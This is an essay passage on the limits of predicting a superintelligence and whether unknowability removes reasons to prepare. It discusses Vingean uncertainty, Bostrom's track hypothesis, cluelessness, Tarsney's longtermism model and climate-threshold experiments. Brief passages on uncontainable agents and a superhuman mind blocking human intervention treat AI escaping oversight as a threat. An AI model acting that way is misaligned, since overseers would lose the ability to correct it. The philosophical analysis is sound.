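If the reasoning is sound, no person can correctly predict every decision of a superintelligence. This conclusion would hold even if a person got only one decision wrong, so the proof doesn't support the far stronger claim that people can predict none of them. The proof also too readily treats making the same decisions as being equally smart. A person who needed a year to work out what the machine decides in a second would hardly be its equal. The predictor might also use tools. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, which makes the same point about chess programs, specifies that their designers give up predicting the exact moves "without machine aid".

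Yampolskiy acknowledges most of these limits. He writes that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, and that people can often foresee where a system will end up without foreseeing its steps. He also calls his result "Unknowability", citing Vinge, though it is much narrower than anything Vinge meant by the word. He also predicts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, those useful for almost any end. He concludes that unpredictability makes perfectly safe AI impossible, but that people can still aim for safer AI because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

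Yampolskiy also draws on older work about computing. Rice's theorem says that no general method can decide for every program whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that the only way to find out what some programs do is to run them. Both claims apply even to programs with no intelligence, so neither can explain why prediction should suddenly fail when superintelligence arrives. Yampolskiy also reports that Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some processes of Wolfram's kind become predictable when described without their small-scale detail.

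### The weak player and the champion

Chess shows how someone can be unable to foresee the steps and nearly certain of the result. Suppose a beginner sits down against the world champion. If the champion has about 20 legal moves each turn and the beginner has no idea which is best, the chance of naming the next forty in order is 1 in 20⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10⁵². (A beginner can spot some forced moves, so the real odds are a little better.) The result is another story. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated D points below the opponent has an expected score of

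1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a beginner rated 1,200 against a champion rated 2,800, D is 1,600 and the expected score is 1 in 10,001. One shouldn't trust the last digits of a formula stretched over so wide a gap, but nobody would bet on the beginner.

As an opponent becomes stronger, we become less sure of the next move but more sure of the final result. Yudkowsky, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, called this a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". It is now usually called Vingean uncertainty.

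People can sometimes predict an outcome even when they can't predict the steps that lead to it. LessWrong explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and an imaginary program called RandomBlue. At each turn, you write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's possible moves is, and RandomBlue picks its own moves at random with exactly those probabilities. You expect the same from both programs on each move, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a decent chance against RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it has found something better than you saw. When RandomBlue does, you conclude that it has picked a bad move by chance. Someone with unlimited computing power could derive the result from correct probabilities for the moves. The rest of us also know something about how each program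 chooses its moves, which our guesses about each move leave out.

The beginner's forecast of losing depends on knowing that the champion wants to win. The champion may want to lose, perhaps because he is playing a nervous child or has bet against himself. If p is the probability that he is trying to win, the beginner's chance of losing is close to p, because the champion can choose whether to win or lose. From the champion's skill, the beginner can predict that he will get the result he wants, but not which result that is.

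The forecast can fail in other ways even when the goal is known. When two champions play each other, a beginner can't predict the winner, because their skills offset each other even though both are far better than he is. Knowing a player's goal also helps predict only the outcomes that affect that goal. A beginner playing a champion knows that he will lose his king, but not which of the other pieces will be left on the board. This is worrying if humanity's survival is one of the outcomes that the goal leaves open. Yampolskiy notes that countless paths lead to any desirable state of the world and thinks that the great majority of them are undesirable and unsafe, mostly because of side effects.

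Greater intelligence does not always make a player's moves unpredictable. In noughts and crosses, everyone can learn perfect play, so no player, however intelligent, can surprise a competent opponent with a better strategy. The real world is at the other extreme, so complex that the stronger player may have options the weaker one doesn't know exist.

### Limits on any mind

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, call an agent "strongly uncontainable" if it can win by means that we could not have invented and would not recognise in advance as successful. In the passages Yampolskiy quotes, one argument for expecting this is that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although the two groups were biologically identical, and there is no obvious reason to think that we are the first generation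 to possess the true laws of the universe. Possibilities nobody has thought of are most damaging to forecasts in this case, and no list of scenarios can eliminate them.

People can still rule some things out, and Nielsen recommended starting with the laws of physics. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that even a dominant AI could not send signals that fast. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover new limits without discovering new physics. Mathematics also sets limits. Researchers have proved that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can efficiently solve a problem Nielsen mentioned, called Succinct Circuit Value. Even modest examples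 of it would need more time and space than anybody could supply.

Vinge had once suggested that any goal humans could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the singularity. He conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that are unattainable.

Nielsen admitted that these limits are arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about the social, political and economic institutions that would follow. He may have been too modest, because physics alone can support some conclusions about politics. If nothing travels faster than light, a message and its reply would take at least 200,000 years to cross a civilisation 100,000 light-years wide, so its distant parts would have to govern themselves or follow rules fixed in advance. The limits do need careful wording. Chemical reactions cannot turn lead into gold, but nuclear reactions, which no alchemist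 had considered, can.

### Predicting from values

Bostrom thought that people could foresee some outcomes with reasonable confidence, and offered three kinds. For example, if the aftermath contains many independent, competing agents, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable. This is sensible, but Bostrom himself suspected that there might be only one agent, in which case this reasoning would not apply.

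He also predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation, spreading through space as a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. One can make this forecast without knowing the machine's exact goal, because matter and energy are useful for nearly any purpose. But it does assume that the goal has no natural stopping point, since a machine designed only to prove one theorem and then switch itself off would not need to colonise other stars.

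Some evidence counts against Bostrom's prediction. A wave moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross our galaxy in about a million years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old, yet nobody has seen such a wave. Fermi's paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations if there are many. Vinge told Kelly that other civilisations may be too weird to interact with, but Bostrom rejected this explanation. By 1998 Vinge thought that intelligent species destroying themselves would explain the silence better than singularities do. Bostrom's prediction is hard to defend if singularities are common, but it could still hold if superintelligence is extremely rare or if ours would be among the first.

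Bostrom's most ambitious proposal was to identify the goals a superintelligence might have, whereas the beginner at the chessboard did not know the stronger player's goal. He believed that people can influence a superintelligence's values, or might even become one, and that its technology would let it make the world conform to those values. He therefore suggested listing the values that many of the most influential people are fairly likely to hold at the time. Each value has an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever that value favours. He thought the world would probably settle into one of these states, as matter throughout the colonised region was gradually arranged to suit the value. He called this the track hypothesis because once events are on one of the tracks, they inevitably follow it to the end.

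If it were true, the future would have few destinations, and people could study them in advance. But it depends on several assumptions:

- The creators succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom allowed for accidents but said that they presuppose "a serious mistake". It would take a further argument to show that such mistakes are unlikely, and he did not give one. His own example of a goal nobody would choose, filling the universe with park benches, shows how bad the result of a mistake could be.
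- The values last. Bostrom thought it obvious that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values. He rightly warned against expecting a machine to rebel as soon as it is clever enough, since that would be human psychology at most. But this removes only one reason to expect change.
- One set of values prevails. Influential people disagree, and their machines might compromise, divide the universe or fight.
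- The values have a maximum worth pursuing. Many people want enough of several things and don't want the most possible of any one.

Vinge's remarks on growing minds bear on whether values last. He compared a person's essence to a thimbleful of indigo dye, which colours the water in a bathtub and leaves a little blue in a swimming pool, but disappears in the Atlantic. He was talking about identity, and mainly about people who enlarge their own minds, so the comparison does not refute a claim about machines with designed goals. But it suggests that the hypothesis is least safe if Bostrom's creators become the superintelligence themselves.

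Bostrom recognized that even if all four assumptions hold, we might know the winning value and still know little about the resulting world. If that value is pleasure, for example, it may be very hard to compute which arrangement of matter would contain the most of it. Without those assumptions, the track hypothesis is best read as a conditional forecast that if a lasting value gains control, the world will come to reflect it. That is worth knowing, but we would still have to find out which values will gain control.

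Some things can be said about the aftermath even when an intelligence's goal is a complete mystery. In a thought experiment on LessWrong, people find a giant alien machine. Its metal pipes would suggest that some parts must keep their shape, and its superconducting cables would suggest an efficient way of moving electrical energy, whatever the energy was for. The finders could infer that great intelligence went into the machine without knowing its purpose. A forecaster has no machine to examine, and can only say that things like energy and materials are likely to be in demand.

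### Which kinds of unpredictability would justify silence

Known probabilities, unknown probabilities and deep uncertainty give no reason to stay silent on any subject. Under deep uncertainty, a single numerical forecast would be misleading, but people can still work out what each model implies and where the models disagree. If there are possibilities nobody has thought of, it is a mistake to treat the list of identified possibilities as complete or to divide all the probability among them, but they are still worth examining.

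Unknowability in principle justifies silence only about what is unknowable. A day-by-day account of a superintelligence's first month is worthless as a forecast, and so is a description of the physics it will discover. The case for silence about what life will be like is also fairly strong, at least for minds very different from ours, although it rests on our failure to imagine such a life rather than on a proof that it is unknowable. None of the arguments justifies silence about outcomes in general.

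Unfortunately, the outcomes people care about most are not the ones they can predict most confidently. We can infer little from physical limits and the demand for energy about whether anyone will be happy. How superhuman minds will treat humans depends on their goals, and the best available forecasts of those goals are conditional.

Anyone who believes that nothing can be known about the aftermath would have to assign equal odds on every question, including whether the event will be good or bad for us, and could neither look forward to it nor fear it. Hardly anyone manages this. Vinge, for example, told Kelly that things are completely unknowable beyond the singularity just after saying that it would be the end of the human era.

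## Whether ignorance removes the reason to prepare

Bostrom held that someone who accepts the unknowability claim has no reason to try to steer the singularity. This seems right, because someone choosing between two acts compares what she expects to follow from each. If she expects the same aftermath either way, it gives her no reason to choose one act over the other.

Someone who believes the aftermath is unknowable can't use it to decide what to do, but she still has ordinary reasons to prevent accidents and hardship before the event. She also has no reason to hurry. Brand feared that people who couldn't see past the event would race towards it, but anyone who races because they expect life to be better afterwards is predicting the aftermath.

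The condition is also harder to meet than it looks. To choose between acts, people need only some reason to think that one will turn out better on average than another, even if they can't picture the outcome. Parents who save money for a newborn baby can't say where she will live or what work she will do, but they expect money to help her in most of the futures they can think of. *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012), from the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, applies similar reasoning to climate change. Someone who doesn't know how far temperatures will rise can still give practical advice about what to do under that uncertainty. The same goes for values, since we have to act without knowing exactly how to weigh the interests of future generations against our own.

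### A choice worked through in numbers

The standard way to compare acts is by expected value. For each act, one multiplies the value of every possible result by its probability and adds up the products. The following figures are only an illustration. Suppose that:

- there is a chance of 0.01 that what people do now will still make a difference after the event;
- if it does, a certain act will raise the probability of a good aftermath by 0.01;
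- a good aftermath is worth 1,000,000 units more than a bad one;
- the act costs 10 units.

The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 units, or 90 net. The act is worth doing, even though it will probably achieve nothing and nobody can describe the good aftermath it might bring.

Now suppose people know that the act will shift the probability by 0.01 but not in which direction. It is as likely to do harm as good, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0, and they would give up 10 units for nothing. This is the situation Bostrom described. The stakes are as high as before, but knowing that doesn't help people decide what to do when they can't tell whether an act would help or harm.

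Research might tell them. If it identifies the better direction 60% of the time, people who act on it can expect to gain 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, or 10 after the cost of acting. They should therefore be willing to spend up to 10 units on the research. More generally, if the research is right with probability *a*, the net gain from acting on it is

100 × (2*a* − 1) − 10,

which is positive only when *a* is above 0.55. Doing slightly better than a coin is not enough.

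Ignorance therefore gives people a reason to study only if study can reduce it, and they can't always tell beforehand whether it can. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the unknowability claim is true, in which case research will do no better than a coin flip. If the claim is false, she thinks research would be right 90% of the time. She should then expect research to be right with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, which makes the net gain 6 units. So she should still pay for some research, even though she thinks it will probably be useless, unless she is more than 87.5% sure of the claim. Vinge held the strong claim only as an intuition, so he may not have been that sure.

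These results depend on the figures. If the chance that present acts will still matter were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the original gain of 100 units would shrink to 0.01, and neither the act nor the research would be worth doing. The example refutes the inference from "we can't picture the aftermath" to "it isn't worth considering", but it can't show that any real project is worthwhile.

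### Cluelessness

Philosophers call the coin-toss case cluelessness: having no basis for judging whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* quotes an early version of this worry from G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 that we know far too little about causes to say what effects two different acts will probably have, except over a fairly short time. Moore thought that no one weighing effects rationally would rely on a forecast that went beyond a few centuries.

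In 2000, James Lenman used this worry to argue against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. Even trivial acts can affect who meets whom and when, and so who is born. Those people affect others in turn, for as long as there are people. The effects anyone can foresee may therefore be a tiny part of the total. If so, consequentialists have almost no idea which acts are right.

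Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that some cluelessness is harmless. Suppose a driver stops to let a stranger cross the road, and the delay changes which child the stranger later has. The child may grow up to be a tyrant, but so might the child who would otherwise have been born, and the driver has no reason to think either more likely. The unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation, so the driver can decide based on the foreseeable ones. Greaves called this simple cluelessness. A more troubling kind, complex cluelessness, arises when people have real reasons to expect both good and bad effects but no way to weigh them against each other. For example, a government that slows research on thinking machines may gain time for precautions, or may let a more careless government build them first.

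In such a case, setting the chance of doing good at exactly 0.5 would be arbitrary. An honest official might say only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.7. With the figures above, the expected gain before costs would then lie between −20 and 40, and the official couldn't say whether acting is better than doing nothing. This problem damages the case for preparing more than the unknowability claim does, because it can arise even when people know a good deal about the aftermath. More study may narrow the range, but it may also turn up new considerations on both sides. Tarsney doesn't resolve this problem, since he assumes that people can assign precise probabilities.

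Another difficulty is that the expected value may not exist. In the Pasadena game, which philosophers use to illustrate this, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, the prize is 2ⁿ/*n* units, which the player wins if *n* is odd and has to pay if *n* is even. The chance of stopping at toss *n* is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value should be

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

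Added in this order, the terms have a sum that approaches about 0.69. But adding the same terms in a different order can make the sum approach any number, and nothing in the game makes one order correct. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that our evidence about humanity's future supports a probability distribution that behaves at least as badly as this one. He proposes an extension of expected value theory that he believes can handle such a distribution and save the case for caring about the very long run. The worked example avoided the problem by giving the aftermath only two possible values. If Wilkinson is right, people need a better method of comparing acts, but they have no less reason to care about the results.

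### Events that cancel earlier influence

People who know which outcome is better may still be unable to bring it about or make it last. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our acts may affect the far future. Tarsney separates two challenges to it, much as the Long Now Foundation separated "impossible" from "irrelevant". The control challenge is that nothing people can do would substantially improve the far future, even if they knew the chances of every result. The epistemic challenge is that some acts would improve it, but people can't tell which.

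Tarsney finds the epistemic challenge much more plausible. He imagines someone with ordinary human abilities who knows the objective chances of every result of every act open to her. She could write a book telling key people how to put civilisation on a good course, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade them to follow her advice. If we can't do anything comparable, it is because of our ignorance. On this view, long-term thinking seems irrelevant mostly because we know so little, so better knowledge would help with both of the Foundation's complaints.

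Some lasting effects are easy to foresee. As Tarsney points out, someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years. But this does no one any good, and the difficulty is finding a difference that both lasts and matters.

In a 2023 model, Tarsney tests how much this difficulty reduces the value of trying. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is a public health programme in poor countries, which he estimates would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is an effort to reduce the risk of civilisation ending within the next thousand years. After those thousand years, "nullifying events" may cancel whatever difference the money made. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation the money saved or, if civilisation had ended, another intelligent species might evolve and replace it.

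If nullifying events occur at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance that none has occurred after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). In the simpler version of the model, humanity never leaves the solar system, and the expected value of reducing the risk is

EV = *p* × *v* × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−*rt*) d*t*.

Here *p* is the amount by which the money raises the chance of surviving the first thousand years, *v* is the value of civilisation per year, and *T* is the latest date civilisation could reach. Unless *r* is extremely small, the integral is close to 1/*r*, so halving the rate of nullifying events doubles the value of the effort.

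Tarsney chooses figures that are unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He sets *v* at 6 billion years of healthy life per year and *T* at 500 million years. With these figures, reducing the risk beats the health programme only if *r* is below about 0.000000012, or roughly one nullifying event every 80 million years. Tarsney considers this threshold extremely demanding.

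In the other version, people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, so *v* is no longer constant and the formula becomes

EV = *p* × ∫₀ᵀ [*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ × *n*(*s*(*t* − *t*₀))] e^(−*rt*) d*t*.

The value per year is now the value on Earth, *v*ₑ, plus the value per settled star, *v*ₛ, times the number of stars within the distance settlement has covered, which *n* gives. Settlement starts at time *t*₀ and spreads at speed *s*. The threshold for *r* rises to about 0.000135, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. Tarsney thinks the true rate is probably lower but could reasonably be higher.

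These thresholds are calculated as if *r* were known, but it isn't. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001. After 1,000 years, the chance that no nullifying event has occurred is about 0.00005 in the first case and 0.90 in the second, so the overall chance is about 0.45. Using the average rate of about 0.005 would give only 0.006. The further ahead one looks, the more this overall chance depends on the possibility that such events are rare.

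Tarsney therefore asks how little confidence in favourable assumptions is enough. He gives space settlement a probability of one in a thousand and, assuming it happens, gives the same probability to nullifying events occurring at most once per million years. These two assumptions make reducing the risk worth about 47 times as much as the health programme. If he adds small chances of faster travel and of enormous computers that run happy simulated minds around each star, the figure rises to about 160 billion.

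Tarsney's main result is that longtermism survives the challenge if people simply maximise expected value. But the result may depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. He estimates that the advantage could depend on a combination of assumptions with a joint probability of around 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Many people doubt that anyone should make decisions on such a basis, and Tarsney considers this a serious remaining worry. The earlier example was much less extreme, since the act had one chance in 10,000 of making the difference.

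A singularity in this century would fall within the first thousand years, so in Tarsney's model it would affect *p* and not *r*. If there is only one chance in a hundred that what people do beforehand will still matter afterwards, and his estimate of *p* has not allowed for this, then *p* becomes a hundred times smaller. In the Earth-bound version, reducing the risk could then never match the health programme. In the space-settlement version, the threshold falls only to about one nullifying event every 23,000 years, because the expected value rises so steeply as *r* falls. A single upheaval, however drastic, reduces the value of preparing only once. But if people face a 1% risk every year of losing their influence, their chance of keeping it for a thousand years is only about one in 20,000, and the chance keeps shrinking after that. This steady loss is therefore a stronger reason than the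 singularity to doubt that the effects of preparation will last.

### The cost of looking far ahead

People who spend their time on remote possibilities have less time for nearer ones. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) calls ethical concern a scarce resource and accuses writers on nanotechnology and human enhancement of squandering it. He describes a pattern in which someone suggests that a technology might be possible, then drops the "if" and names a consequence that demands attention now. For example, if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. The argument then becomes that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder, however remote its success may be.

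Some of Nordmann's examples concern forecasts. In one, paralysed patients using brain implants to spell out words could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, they might communicate at nearly the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that selecting letters through intense concentration is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

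Nordmann also criticised Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level machine intelligence rests on a big assumption that could prove false. Bostrom concluded that it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that this treats a lack of proof that something is impossible as sufficient reason to take it seriously. His logic is fair, but the example was unlucky, because few people would now say that human-level AI by 2050 is too incredible to discuss. If ethicists had considered only what seemed credible in 2007, they would have started on the subject later.

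Nordmann wanted ethicists to pay more attention to technologies that already existed or were close. Deep brain stimulation, for instance, was already changing patients' movements and moods at the flick of a switch. He didn't object to imagining enhanced humans as a way of thinking about human nature, as long as nobody mistook this for foresight. He also thought that when someone promises a technological future, people should ask how credible the promise is and why they should accept it. Hanson and Sandberg would presumably have welcomed this kind of inquiry.

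Nordmann comes closer to the unknowability claim when he argues that people can't really imagine themselves as other than they are, and so have no standpoint from which to judge whether an enhanced humanity would be better. If he is right, it may be impossible to say which of two very strange futures is preferable. But people could still prefer a future in which humanity survives to one in which it is wiped out.

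The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that keeping ethicists away from speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. She called speculation a red herring. She thought people should focus on whatever will do the most good, which may mean preparing for an unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. She also doubted that Nordmann's problem about judging an enhanced humanity exists.

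Roache has the better principle. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 units is as bad in expectation as a certain loss of 10, so it would be odd to ignore only one of them. But her principle works only if people estimate the probabilities sensibly, and Nordmann gives good reasons to suspect that enthusiasts don't. A scenario that someone describes vividly and often can come to seem likely without any new evidence. His warnings are useful even to people who follow Roache's principle and reject his conclusion.

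Nordmann's claim about waste is harder to assess. Armin Grunwald points out that if the critics are right, much of nanoethics is misguided, dealing with irrelevant ideas while important developments go unexamined. Nordmann's examples show that the pattern exists, but they do not establish how much attention it takes from other subjects. Some people who write about immortality might never have written about brain implants. Speculation can also be useful even if the scenario never comes true. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, a later defence of speculation, argues that it can bring out neglected values, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and raise questions that would otherwise go unasked.

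### Acting now or waiting

Someone might agree that the aftermath matters but think it too early to act. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a classic argument for waiting in a 1974 paper about environmental preservation. Suppose a government is considering whether to flood a valley for a dam, which is equally likely to bring a gain of 50 units or a loss of 40. If the government builds now, the expected gain is 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 40 = 5, which seems worthwhile. But if it will know in a year which result to expect, it can wait and build only if it expects a gain, which raises the expected gain to 0.5 × 50 = 25. Building now would therefore lose 20 units of option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

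This is a reason to postpone acts that can't be undone, which may include creating a mind more capable than its makers, but it isn't a reason to postpone thinking. In the example, the information arrives by itself after a year, while in reality somebody usually has to look for it. People also need to know which acts are irreversible before they can decide which to postpone.

Waiting has option value only if the choice remains open. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described how waiting can close it, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. For this reason, Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, says it is most useful to identify and analyse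 ethical issues in advance, so that policy doesn't lag behind the technology.

The earlier example can show how the two dangers trade off. A correct push was worth 100 units before costs. Now suppose that people become better at choosing the right direction over time but lose influence:

| When people act | Chance of choosing the better direction | Share of influence left | Expected gain before cost |
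|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.60 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Midway | 0.75 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Late | 0.90 | 0.2 | 16 |

With these invented figures, the best time to act is midway. If influence lasted longer, waiting would be better. If it vanished within days, as it might in a very fast transition, people would have to act early or not at all, even if their judgement was only slightly better than a guess.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct. This helps even when nobody can predict what will go wrong. But it requires someone to watch for trouble and to keep the power to intervene, and a superhuman mind might not allow that.

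### Leaving the questions to successors

Perhaps people today needn't answer these questions because someone better qualified will come along, as Yudkowsky believed in 1998. Successors will at least have seen more of what happened, and they may also be wiser. Nordmann also warns that telling future people what is good for them is paternalistic. Some people argue that preparing for anything except the creation of trustworthy machines is a waste of effort, because trustworthy machines will solve the remaining problems better than we could, and our solutions won't matter if the machines can't be trusted.

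This is a sensible way to treat many questions, but it already involves steering. Someone who wants to leave the future to trustworthy machines has to know what would make them trustworthy and how to build them that way. Capability alone doesn't make a machine trustworthy. Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence that fills the universe with park benches would be better than any person at almost everything, but it would be a terrible choice to decide what the universe should be used for.

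In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that people can leave many problems to superintelligent machines that do what their makers intend. But they argue that people can't leave all of them, because some problems will arise before such machines are available, and some opportunities to solve them will have passed by then. For example, if a small group seizes power while the technology is still developing, it may ignore later advice about fair government, however good. The danger is greatest where there is a risk of lock-in, meaning that a feature of society, once set, could persist for a very long time.

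A defender of leaving things to successors could answer that people today are bad at judging which questions are urgent, and that a hasty answer may constrain successors as much as neglect would. A treaty dividing up other planets, written by people who know almost nothing about living there, might be worse than no treaty. That is a good reason to settle as little as possible in advance, and to decide how later choices will be made rather than what they will be. Even so, some decisions cannot be postponed. A mathematical conjecture will be just as open in a hundred years, but somebody will be giving orders to the first superhuman machine, if it takes orders, on the day it starts running.

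## Evidence on whether people stop thinking ahead

The writers who complained between 1998 and 2004 gave testimony but didn't measure the effect. Their testimony implies a testable causal claim that people who hear that an event's aftermath is unknowable think and plan less about it than they otherwise would.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would describe the same transformative event to two randomly assigned groups, telling one that the aftermath is uncertain and the other that it is unknowable. Both descriptions would need to give the same date, size and chance of a good outcome. Researchers could then offer everyone twenty minutes' paid work on a plan for the aftermath and count who accepted, or ask people to divide a sum of money between a project that pays off before the event and one that pays off after it. They should also ask whether people believed what they read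 and whether they concluded that planning was useless. Otherwise, if the two groups behaved alike, researchers couldn't tell whether readers never reached that conclusion or reached it and planned anyway.

Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 50% of people who read "uncertain" would take up the offer, compared with 40% of those who read "unknowable". The researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 25 in each, they would probably miss the difference.

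Researchers already use this method on related questions. In *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) compared four ways of presenting scientific uncertainty to a sample of 2,247 Americans. The topics were climate change, genetically modified food labelling, and machinery hazards, and the outcomes included what readers intended to do. They describe earlier findings about the effects of communicating uncertainty as inconsistent, so relying on any single experiment would be unwise.

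Reading one paragraph is also weak exposure compared with spending years among people who repeat the claim. Testing Hanson's complaint about rebukes on mailing lists would require a different study, perhaps one that checked whether discussions ended sooner after someone declared the subject unknowable. Even those results would be hard to interpret, because people may declare a subject unknowable when the discussion is already slowing down.

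The experiments and surveys most relevant to the complaint study uncertain thresholds, complicated issues, fear of war and the limits of imagination. None compares telling people that the future is "uncertain" with telling them that it is "unknowable". Each of these factors can produce something that looks like a failure to think ahead, but the mechanisms differ, and not all of them would affect someone who has heard that the future is unknowable.

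### Uncertain thresholds and free riding

The clearest example of people abandoning precaution under uncertainty comes from a game about avoiding a disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Germany play it for real money in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost a large sum. Players first made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of their own contributions, then decided what to give. The instructions did not mention climate change.

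Ten groups played each of the game's four versions. In the simplest, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In another, the threshold was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, the loss was €15 but the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200. In the last, both were uncertain. After the players had contributed, a computerised spinning wheel determined any uncertain values.

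When only the size of the loss was uncertain, groups gave 155.5 chips on average, against 150.9 when both the loss and the threshold were known. The difference was not statistically significant. All ten groups facing an uncertain loss avoided the disaster, compared with eight out of ten under full certainty. When the threshold was uncertain, average contributions fell to about 77 chips, or 80 when the loss was uncertain too. All twenty of those groups suffered the disaster. Sixteen had given so little that it was certain, and the other four had left its probability at 80% or more.

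The players were still thinking about the danger, but they were responding to a change in their incentives. When the threshold is 150, each player's equal share is 15 chips, which costs €6. If the other nine give their shares, a player who gives nothing saves €6 but loses €0.75 in chip payments and causes the €15 loss, so contributing leaves that player better off. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the probability of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. With the €0.05 payment, an expensive chip returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group, so each player would prefer that the others buy it.

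The players' promises also suggest calculation rather than apathy. Under threshold uncertainty they proposed higher group targets than before, about 166 chips instead of 152, and then gave half as much. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said they had used their proposals to motivate others.

In a follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much threshold uncertainty cooperation could survive. Suppose everyone is giving enough to be safe whatever the threshold turns out to be. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and forgoes €0.05, a net gain of €0.95. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, holding back that chip adds 1/*w* to the probability of losing €15. Contributing is therefore worthwhile as long as

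15/*w* ≥ 0.95,

which means that *w* can be no more than about 15.8. The experiment used five ranges, all centred on 150, with a hundred students playing each.

| Possible threshold (chips) | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
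| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The break comes where the theory puts it. In the 145–155 version, the six groups that were not completely safe still had at least a 30% chance of escaping, while in the 140–160 version every group went over. (The figures for the first and last rows match those of the 2012 experiment so closely that the two papers probably share those groups, so they should not count as a replication.)

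These results would apply to governments or companies that have to share the cost of precautions without knowing how much precaution is enough. They don't support the complaint that calling an event unknowable discourages people from thinking about its consequences, because the players knew the odds and reasoned from them. They also suggest that convincing people the aftermath is partly knowable would do little for cooperation unless it greatly narrowed the uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg instead recommend enforcement, and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

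Free riding might still explain some of the neglect that Hanson and Bostrom noticed. Anyone who works out something useful about the aftermath does all the work, while everybody shares the benefit. So people would do too little of this work even if nobody had called the subject unknowable.

The version with an uncertain loss is closer to the dispute about the singularity, since its players knew what would trigger the event but not exactly how much they would lose. They prepared just as hard as players who knew everything, which is mildly encouraging. But they did know that the event would cost them between €10 and €20, whereas someone who believes the aftermath is unknowable doesn't know whether it will be good or bad.

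People disagree about whether it helps to warn of a danger whose threshold is uncertain. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews the experiments and reports that players who face an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than players who face no threshold. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that tipping points are too uncertain and seem too abstract to prompt action or to help governments set goals. The experiments answer only part of that objection, because a student playing at a computer is told the threshold's range and the exact loss from crossing it, while a voter who reads about a tipping point usually knows neither.

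### Helplessness and deference

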